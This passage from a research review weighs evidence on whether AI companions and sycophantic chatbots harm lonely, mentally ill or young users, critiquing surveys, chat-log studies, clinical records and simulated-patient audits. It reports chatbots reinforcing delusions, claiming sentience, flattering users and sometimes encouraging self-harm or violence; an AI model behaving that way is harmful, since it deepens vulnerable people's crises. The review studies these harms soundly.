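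Zhang and colleagues use the same numbers to compare people with large and small social networks. A large network was associated with 1.24 points more well-being than a small one among light users, but only 0.80 points more among heavy users. They suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits people get from their friends and relatives, a form of social displacement. Both interpretations describe the same coefficient, and a survey taken at a single time can't be used to determine which is right. The announcement implied that heavy use is associated with lower well-being among isolated people, but neither interpretation implies this.

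The announcement is right that isolated heavy users were doing worse than the average participant, but this reflects their baseline risk, since isolated light users were doing much worse still. Heavy use would look harmful specifically among isolated people seeking companionship only if network size, intensity and purpose interacted, and the paper's main results include no test of all three together. The announcement may draw on an older analysis. The abstract of an early version also singled out people without strong human support and, like the announcement, counted 244 people who donated their chats. The revised paper has 237 donors and no longer includes the claim about people without strong support.

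The higher well-being of heavy users also needs cautious interpretation. The intensity scale covers time spent and the number of chatbots a person confides in, but it also includes whether people are proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Cheerful people may agree with such statements more readily. People with many friends already score high on well-being, which leaves less room for heavy users among them to score higher. Among the chat donors, there was no significant link between intensity and well-being.

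The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026) went further than Stanford's account of the survey, classifying the finding as a case in which chatbots had "directly led to psychological harm". It is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the OECD's official views. The survey can't establish that chatbots harmed any group of users, because it doesn't show what their well-being would have been without the chatbot.

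### The same users a year later

Following people over time can at least show what came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of those 439 had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used chatbots intensely at the start were more likely to continue, and later used them more for companionship.

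How people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later use. The evidence of harm comes from indirect effects, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the link between early and later use by the link between later use and later well-being. For intensity of use, these links were 0.42 and −0.08, giving an indirect effect of about −0.03. The indirect effect was −0.02 for both disclosing personal things and companionship as judged from people's descriptions. For companionship as people's stated main use, it was −0.01 and not significant.

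These effects are tiny. An indirect effect of −0.02 means that people one standard deviation higher in early use ended up about 0.03 points lower on the 7-point well-being scale through this path. More seriously, the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who became depressed in the spring and then started spending evenings with a chatbot would contribute to the link between use and lower well-being, even if the chatbot did no harm. When the researchers simulated use at earlier points in the year, the link with well-being was weaker at points closer to the first survey. This is what one would expect if much of the link reflects how people felt when they took the second survey.

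The evidence for displacement has the same weakness. People who used chatbots more intensely at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two again gives about −0.02. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether anyone had begun spending less time with others. Perhaps people who had always seen few friends talked to chatbots more.

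The follow-up could also have missed harm. About half the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year at the first survey. If it had made them unhappy by then, adjusting for their well-being in that survey would hide that harm. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't show how the 743 people who never answered again fared.

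The analysis did not test whether people with small social networks fared worse than others. Zhang and colleagues list offline support and loneliness among the traits that future research should examine.

### Loneliness and chatbot use in both directions

Surveying the same people more times gives a better view of the order of events. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one of its four surveys, 979 answered all of them (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, 26 to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, for example for company or advice on life decisions. So, unlike the Character.AI surveys, the panel included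 many people who did not use chatbots in this way.

The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader scale of social connection. They examined whether loneliness predicted chatbot use four months later, and whether chatbot use predicted loneliness over the same interval.

| Measure | Loneliness predicted more chatbot use | Chatbot use predicted more loneliness |
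|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | yes | yes |
| Social connection | yes | no |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn's explanation is that chatbot use affects passing feelings of isolation more than people's stable view of their social lives. This is plausible because a stable measure leaves less change to detect. But a single question is also less reliable than a longer scale, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

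They also asked about major life events, such as a breakup or a move. These events did not predict more chatbot use, so they are less likely to explain the link. Gradual changes could still explain it. A person whose depression slowly deepens may first turn to a chatbot for comfort and only later report feeling cut off from others, making it look as if the chatbot caused the isolation.

The panel shows an average pattern, and the published summaries do not compare people who started out very lonely with everyone else. The Association for Psychological Science says the effect on severely lonely people is unknown. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace proper food.

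### Types of user

Some researchers think there are several kinds of user who fare differently, which an average does not show. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but session length did not. Longer sessions were associated with problematic use, and so indirectly with loneliness, but loneliness may be a cause of problematic use as well as a result of it.

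Liu and colleagues also sorted the users into seven types. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) lists the types, which include "Well-Adjusted Moderate", "Lonely Moderate" and "Fulfilled Dependent". Liu and colleagues conclude that similar use can lead to very different outcomes, and that a one-size-fits-all approach to AI companionship may be ethically problematic. The types are weak support for these conclusions, because loneliness was one of the traits used to form them. Grouping people partly by loneliness will produce some lonely groups and some contented ones, even if chatbots affect nobody.

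Sahandi and Banks studied 467 adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. They grouped these adults by how they related to the AI, without using loneliness as a criterion. The five resulting profiles ranged from people who treated the AI as an object to an "intimate-bonded" group, about 6.5% of the sample, who felt closest to it.

The most attached users, the intimate-bonded group, were the least lonely. They averaged 2.63 on a 7-point loneliness scale, compared with 4.05 among those who treated the AI as an object. This doesn't fit the idea that bonding with a chatbot makes people lonely, but the profiles explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and the intimate-bonded group had only about 30 members. One of the three loneliness questions also asked how often people lacked companionship, so someone who counts the chatbot as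 a companion could answer "rarely" even if they hadn't seen a friend for months. Users whom the AI failed to comfort may also have stopped using it before the survey.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied quasi-experimental methods to Reddit posts from before and after people started using a companion. In a quasi-experiment, researchers don't assign people to use a companion, so they compare how users change with how similar non-users change. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an account of the work by the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports short-term comfort but possible harm to well-being and human relationships over two years.

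This fits Folk and Dunn's finding, and the before-and-after comparison improves on a single survey. But matching people on their past posts can't account for something they never posted about. If users take up a companion just as their lives start to go wrong, their posts will become more distressed than those of the matched group whether or not the companion affects them. People who write publicly about their companions may also differ from those who don't.

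### Harm, selection or a loop?

The link between using AI companions and low well-being has three possible explanations. Companions may harm people, unhappy people may seek out companions, or both may happen, with loneliness leading to chatbot use that makes the loneliness worse.

There is good evidence that unhappy people seek out AI companions. In Folk and Dunn's panel, loneliness came before heavier chatbot use on both measures. This selection could account for much of the gap in the Character.AI survey, although the weak link with network size suggests that having few confidants is only a small part of it.

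The evidence of harm is weaker. It comes mainly from one of Folk and Dunn's two measures, the small indirect effects in the Character.AI follow-up, and the Reddit posts. The randomised trials found little lasting effect on loneliness, but they were too short to rule out harm that takes a year to develop. Even if companions do cause harm, these surveys don't show that the same amount of use harms isolated people more than others. If anything, the clearest interaction between use and network size, in the Character.AI survey, suggests that use harms isolated people less.

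A loop therefore seems possible, but it need not be a downward spiral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of isolation leads to 0.2 points more chatbot use, and each extra point of use leads to 0.2 points more isolation. A breakup that adds one point of isolation would then add another 0.04 points through chatbot use, and the next round would add less than 0.002. Lasting habits would increase the total somewhat, but isolation would keep escalating only if each round added more than the last. Folk and Dunn found no significant change in average social chatbot use over the year, so most people were probably not in such a spiral, though a few could have been without noticeably affecting the average.

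Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. In one, researchers would pay a random half of regular users to stop for several months. In the other, they would reduce loneliness in a random half of users by means other than a chatbot and record how much both halves used their chatbots.

| Explanation | If people stop using companions | If people become less lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy people seek companions | loneliness stays the same | chatbot use falls |
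| Companions cause loneliness | loneliness falls | chatbot use stays the same |
| Both, in a loop | loneliness falls | chatbot use falls |

Results from the first few weeks without a companion could be misleading, because people who are attached to a chatbot may miss it. For the second experiment, researchers could give half the participants a texting partner, which made Canadian students less lonely in the University of British Columbia trial. Texting might also reduce the time people spend with a chatbot, so the other half would need an equally time-consuming activity.

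A stopping experiment could also show whether isolated people are more susceptible, but even if half the participants were isolated, it would need about 3,100 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effect on isolated people and the effect on others. A cheaper option is a panel study in which researchers recruit people before they take up a companion and ask them every month about chatbot use, loneliness and time spent with others. It couldn't rule out every hidden cause, but it would show whether people started spending less time with others before or after they turned to the chatbot.

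## Are people with mental illness at greater risk?

Surveys of chatbot users provide little evidence about psychiatric crises, because these are rare and leave people too unwell to fill in questionnaires. People with a mental illness have a high baseline risk whatever an assistant does. It is less clear whether a sycophantic assistant harms them more than it harms others.

The main worry is delusions, which are false beliefs that people hold despite clear evidence against them. Journalists often call it "AI psychosis" when someone becomes delusional during long conversations with a chatbot, but psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reported cases can't show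 that chatbots cause psychosis.

### How a delusion could grow in conversation

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposed process to *folie à deux*, in which one person's delusion grows stronger through contact with another person.

1. He tells the assistant that the digits may be a message.
2. The assistant calls this a striking pattern and suggests what the message could mean.
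3. He becomes more confident and returns with a more elaborate theory, which now includes the assistant's suggestions.
4. His sister tells him it is a coincidence. He finds the assistant easier to talk to, so he stops discussing the subject with her and loses the person most likely to object.

The assistant then responds to the more elaborate theory, and the cycle repeats. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis do so over days or weeks. They may first lose sleep and withdraw from other people.

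The experiments on ordinary adults support parts of this account. Sycophancy made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less satisfied with their social contacts, though they didn't see other people any less. But this certainty is very different from a delusion, such as believing that number plates carry messages, and it would be unethical to try to make people delusional in an experiment.

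In an October 2026 news report, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Dupré (2026) wrote that new research linked extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including self-harm. The research is a paper, *Tool or Companion?*, in which Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) draw on earlier studies to argue that warmth and sycophancy can create a feedback loop like the one above. The paper presents no new data on patients or users, so it adds no evidence of how often such harm occurs.

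### Why agreement may affect each illness differently

An agreeable reply can reinforce different problems depending on what a person is going through. Most of the table follows the clinical profiles used to simulate patients in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

| Condition | What the user may bring | What agreement could do |
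|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | a sense that chance events have a hidden meaning | confirm the meaning and add to it |
| Mania | great confidence, urgency and little need for sleep | encourage a risky plan and keep the person awake |
| Depression | a belief that they are worthless and a burden | make the belief seem reasonable and support withdrawal |
| Suicidal thinking | a belief that nothing can improve | remove a reason to wait or seek help |
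| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | a doubt that demands reassurance | bring brief relief, so that the person asks again |

Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, and people with suicidal thoughts can benefit from talking about them. An assistant can sympathise with someone's despair without agreeing that the future is hopeless. In an example from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this.

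### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about delusional spirals, conversations in which a user and a chatbot keep building on a delusion. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled every message for 28 kinds of content, such as delusional thinking, and agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of the labels in a test sample.

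About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of chatbot messages met at least one of the researchers' criteria for sycophancy, but this figure may overstate the problem. One criterion, met by 36% of chatbot messages, was summarising what the user had just said, which a good listener also does.

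Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send them.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. Users expressed thoughts of violence towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases, though one passage of the paper says 17%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

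These logs can't show how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues kept only logs that contained signs of delusions. They also can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

Mehta and colleagues used essentially the same logs to test whether the chatbots influenced users or only echoed them. Their model predicts whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

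$$\text{log-odds} = a + b\,z_{\text{chatbot}} + c\,z_{\text{user}}$$

Each $z$ is a running total for either the user or the chatbot that jumps when that party endorses a delusion and then fades over the following turns. The coefficients $b$ and $c$ give the strength of each influence. A second equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's messages. Removing $b$ made the predictions significantly worse (p < 0.001), which suggests that chatbots do more than echo their users.

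Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots, halving in about half a turn. The chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The strongest influence overall was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a delusional claim it made an hour ago can lead to another. An assistant therefore needs to be able to correct a bad answer as well as avoid giving one.

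The model relies on the order of messages, so it can't prove causation. If a user spends an evening on a theory about faster-than-light travel, both the user and the chatbot will produce delusional messages close together, and the chatbot's earlier messages will help predict the user's later ones even if they had no effect. A run of sleepless nights could produce a similar pattern. The labels describe what people wrote rather than how firmly they believed it, so the analysis doesn't directly test whether users became more confident. It also doesn't test whether they lost touch with people who would have objected.

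### Psychiatric records

In individual cases, it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from other possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional during heavy chatbot use. The chatbot had encouraged her beliefs, but she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He later began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, while medication was having limited effect. The chatbot may have made his existing psychosis harder to treat.

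Larger studies of patient records at least start from a defined group. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, his group searched the records of 53,974 Danish psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found these words in the notes of 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The main problem was delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

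Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so dividing 38 by 53,974 does not give a rate of harm. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and says that chatbots are risky for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The search probably did miss many cases of harm, but it probably missed even more harmless use, since a doctor has less reason to record that a patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe. The researchers also stress that the notes can't show how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

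An American study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis who had relevant notes about AI.

| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| "AI psychosis", as judged by three raters | 28 |
| Neutral use of AI | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of using a chatbot | 28 |

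Some patients had delusions about AI but no record of talking to it, and they were as numerous as the patients with "AI psychosis". New technologies have long appeared in delusions, so a delusion about ChatGPT isn't evidence that ChatGPT caused it. In 64% of the "AI psychosis" cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing problem.

Seventeen people in the "AI psychosis" group (about 61%) were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. This may mean people are most susceptible while a delusion is still forming. The difference may also arise because people in a first episode are younger and use chatbots more, or because doctors take longer histories from new patients.

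The study links the cases to the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an unusually sycophantic model, because most of them appeared after it. This is weak evidence, because the months after the release made up 57% of the study period, so most cases would be expected to fall there even at a constant monthly rate. Chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were also growing, which could have increased the number of recorded cases.

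Some clinicians have seen few such cases. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that he expected a wave of patients at his clinic that never came. A single clinic might see almost no cases of a condition that affected one user in 100,000, but that rate would still mean 1,000 people affected among 100 million users. Torous also contributed to a 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the reviewers concluded that nobody yet knows how often sycophancy occurs in this setting or how it affects users.

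### Simulated patients

Researchers can run controlled experiments by replacing the patient with a language model. Weilnhammer and colleagues used one to play users with five vulnerabilities: psychosis, mania, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment (a fear of abandonment that leads people to seek constant reassurance). Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. The researchers ran every combination of vulnerability and aim three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

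Among simulated users with mental illness, the chatbots behaved worst with those who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They behaved better with simulated healthy users who had the same six aims. Their behaviour worsened as conversations went on, most steeply with psychosis and mania. The results for obsessive-compulsive disorder may understate the risk, because reassurance looks harmless in a ten-turn conversation but can keep the disorder going over months.

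Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and GPT-5 averaged 3.02, while Grok 4 had the worst score. Claude models had played both the user and the judge, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored best, at 1.9, when GPT-5 played both roles.

The researchers also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They took conversations in which a chatbot had given a clearly concerning answer, replaced that answer with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that chatbots build on their own earlier messages. Because the researchers changed the answer themselves, the result is evidence that it affected the later replies.

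This evidence is about chatbots, though, not patients. A simulated user can't become ill, and because the researchers had told it to provoke failures, the scores don't reflect ordinary use. Clinicians also disagreed about what counted as concerning. When 27 of them rated samples of the conversations, their scores correlated at only 0.41 with each other and 0.49 with the model's.

### How many users show signs of a crisis?

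In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change considerably as its methods improved.

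These figures don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because some people would have psychosis or suicidal thoughts in any given week without it. Suppose 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. If 65 would have shown them without ChatGPT, it has added five cases, and if 75 would have, it has prevented five. OpenAI's figure would be 70 either way. The row on emotional attachment concerns ChatGPT directly, but it doesn't show whether attached users are worse off than they would otherwise be.

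The estimates of how many users are in distress are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. If only 30 in 100,000 users had symptoms and OpenAI's system wrongly flagged another 40, the estimate would still be 70. More than half of the flagged users would be well, even though the system would be wrong about only one healthy user in 2,500. It would also miss anyone who never mentions their symptoms to ChatGPT. The estimates do establish that a widely used assistant will often talk to people in a crisis, whether or not it contributed to the crisis.

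### Evidence that chatbots can help patients

The best evidence of benefit is a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers to provide therapy. Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Moore and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that symptoms fell significantly more among people who used the chatbot. Because the trial was randomised, it is stronger evidence of cause than any of the studies of harm in patients.

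The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from receiving attention or expecting to improve. The trial also can't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist. Staff monitored Therabot's conversations, which nobody does when a person confides in an ordinary assistant. The results don't apply to psychosis or mania, the conditions that cause the most concern. Østergaard says he is "not impressed" by the trials of therapy chatbots so far.

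The most cited evidence that chatbots can help with suicidal thoughts is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without a chatbot. Students whom Replika had made worse may also have stopped using it before the survey. But the 19 people with delusional spirals were also a selected group who judged for themselves how the chatbot had affected them. Anyone who accepts their accounts as a sign of possible harm should also accept the students' accounts as a sign of possible benefit.

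### Diagnosis, current state or design?

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that harm arises from a combination of the user's vulnerability, their pattern of use and the chatbot's design. No study has compared how well these three factors predict harm in the same patients, but the existing evidence suggests that a past diagnosis is the least useful predictor.

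Most of Vanderbilt's "AI psychosis" patients were in their first episode, so a check for an earlier diagnosis of psychosis would probably have missed them. It would also have missed the woman Pierre and colleagues describe, and it would flag many people who are well. Someone with bipolar disorder may be stable for years, then depressed in March and manic in June, and an assistant's agreement could harm them differently in each state. Signs of a person's current state, such as a week without sleep or a sudden plan to spend all their savings, indicate the danger better than a diagnosis does.

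Because each simulated patient had active symptoms, the simulations allow a rough comparison between the effects of a user's current state and a chatbot's design. In a calculation from Weilnhammer and colleagues' published statistics, the choice of chatbot explained about twice as much of the variation in concerning behaviour as the simulated condition did. It explained slightly less than the condition, the user's aim and the interaction between them combined. The result depends on which chatbots the researchers chose, and it covers chatbot behaviour, not patient outcomes. Still, a company can improve its model's design for everyone without knowing who is ill.

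To find out what predicts harm in real patients, researchers need chat logs and medical histories from the same people. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to combine them, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If detailed enough, these records could show whether a patient's symptoms began before or after the chatbot started agreeing with them.

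## Are children, teenagers and older people at greater risk?

A company rarely knows whether a user has a mental illness, but it can ask for a date of birth. Many companies and lawmakers already treat minors differently, and there are two arguments for doing so. The first is that minors are more susceptible because their judgement, identity and social skills are still forming. The second is that they can't consent to risks as adults can. The second argument holds even if a sycophantic assistant is no more harmful to a 14-year-old than to a 40-year-old.

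### Susceptibility and consent

There are plausible reasons to think minors are more susceptible. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), notes that adolescents already have strong emotional reactions while the brain networks that regulate emotion are still maturing. It adds that teenagers may be less likely to question what a chatbot tells them.

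Psychologist Thao Ha argues in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) that teenagers learn to resolve conflicts and see other points of view through emotional encounters with friends, partners and family. If an assistant blames the friend every time a 13-year-old describes a falling-out, she misses practice in working out how the friend sees it, which adults have usually had already. A three-week trial that measured loneliness would not detect this harm.

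But teenagers have protection that many adults lack. Most see classmates and teachers five days a week and live with someone who may notice if they stop sleeping. An isolated adult can go for days without meeting anybody who disagrees with the chatbot.

The consent argument doesn't depend on any of this. An adult who knows that an AI companion flatters people, and still wants it, has some claim to be left alone. A child's agreement carries less authority, so parents and the law decide for the child and are supposed to act in the child's interest. The argument applies only where there is some risk, since nobody thinks a child's use of a calculator requires consent. It also doesn't determine which uses to forbid, and a parent could reasonably refuse a romantic companion but allow help with algebra.

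If a trial showed that 15-year-olds and adults react alike to sycophancy, the susceptibility argument would no longer support extra protection for 15-year-olds, but the consent argument still would. If 20-year-olds turned out to be as susceptible as 15-year-olds, the susceptibility argument would favour protecting both, but the consent argument would still apply only to minors. The consent argument is weakest for people just under 18, because they understand about as much as people who have just turned 18.

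Parents also can't make decisions about chatbot use they don't know about. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American parents say their teenager uses chatbots, but 64% of teenagers say they do. More than four in ten children told Common Sense Media (2026), a child-safety group, that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) reports that, in another survey, 63% of the teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Some of them may have been asking about something they could not safely tell their parents, which is a reason not to require parental consent for all use.

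### How many confide in chatbots?

Survey results differ widely, partly because the questions differ. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of the same age group is widely quoted for its finding that *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. That figure includes anyone who had ever tried one, and ChatGPT counted as a companion if a teenager used it to talk about their day. The California School Boards Association's blog gives the narrower results in *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

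Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, and his colleagues asked people aged 12 to 21 in early 2025, and again that November, whether they had used AI for mental health advice. HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI* (2025) reports the first result, and Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports the second. The table also includes a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes that survey.

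| Survey | Ages | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 13–17 | emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew | 13–17 | casual conversation | 16% |
| Common Sense Media | 13–17 | emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | 13–17 | any social use | 33% |
| McBain, early 2025 | 12–21 | mental health advice | 13.1% |
| McBain, November 2025 | 12–21 | mental health advice | 19.2% |
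| JED | 9–17 | schoolwork, and also company or help with stress | nearly two-thirds |

JED's figure is much higher than the others. The students it surveyed attended 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, so they are not a random sample of the country. Its question also covered being stressed or overwhelmed, which includes some fairly ordinary uses. For example, one 17-year-old told NPR that she has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she has too many. A 15-year-old gave an example closer to the concerns about sycophancy, in which he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK.

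McBain's figures include young adults, who use chatbots for mental health advice more than minors do. In early 2025, 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 had done so. If the sample was spread evenly across ages 12 to 21, the rate among 12-to-17-year-olds was only about 7%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, compared with 12% of teenagers in a Pew survey a few months earlier. People in their twenties therefore seem more vulnerable than minors in terms of exposure, although minors may be catching up.

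Logs of what children type avoid the problem of how to word survey questions. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed messages from 3,363 young people whose parents had installed Aura, a monitoring app. It counted each day on which a child used a particular chatbot app, and on 62% of these days the child used the chatbot as a tool. Violent themes appeared on 15%, sexual role-play on 15%, romantic role-play on 8% and friend-like conversation on 6%. Violence and sexual or romantic role-play were relatively more common among younger users.

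These are shares of days rather than of children, so heavy users count for more. The typical child used chatbots on four days, while the heaviest user did so on 247. Parents who pay for a monitoring app may also have had a reason to worry. Most of the researchers work for the company that sells the app. The app did not record the chatbots' replies, so the data can't show how often a chatbot went along with what a child had written.

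### Do teenagers respond more strongly?

None of the trials of sycophancy or warmth described earlier included minors, so they can't show whether minors are more or less susceptible than adults. Folk and Dunn's year-long panel also included only adults. Writers on teenagers still rely on this research. Nagata and colleagues, for example, cite the *Science* experiments on quarrels when explaining why AI may be a problem for adolescents, without mentioning that the participants were adults. They do acknowledge that research on AI and mood has mainly studied adults, and that most of the evidence on adolescents comes from surveys at a single point in time.

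The experiment in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) comes closest to a test with minors. In it, 284 children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, saw two short conversations in which a chatbot comforts a student whose classmates have ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot talks like a friend, saying it cares and is proud of the student. In the other, it is kind but more formal, and mentions that AI has no feelings. Both chatbots encourage the student to raise the matter with the group.

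| Preferred chatbot | Children | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Formal | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

The percentages leave out people who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. The comparison between generations is hard to interpret because the article is inconsistent about whether parents were choosing for their child or for themselves. A parent who enjoys a friendly chatbot may still want a more reserved one for a 12-year-old.

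The children felt closer to the friend-like chatbot (3.62 versus 2.83 on a 5-point scale) and trusted it somewhat more. They also rated it 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, a bigger gap than the 0.31 points for trust, though only the gap in trust was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a company could make its chatbot more formal with little loss of helpfulness, but the 0.41-point gap makes this doubtful.

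Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the formal one. Kim and colleagues describe the friend-like style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. But the two-thirds of children who chose it had an average anxiety score of 51.3, on a scale where the national average is 50, while the roughly 35 who chose the formal chatbot averaged 44.9. A more accurate description is that most children like a friendly chatbot and a small minority with unusually low anxiety prefers a formal one. Differences in social isolation were weaker, and depression did not differ significantly.

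The children only read the conversations, so the experiment measures how much the chatbots appeal to them but not whether they cause harm. The parents also rated how close they felt to each chatbot, but the article analyses only the children's ratings. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether the friendly style affects children more strongly than adults. The younger children trusted the friend-like chatbot slightly more than the older ones did, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust.

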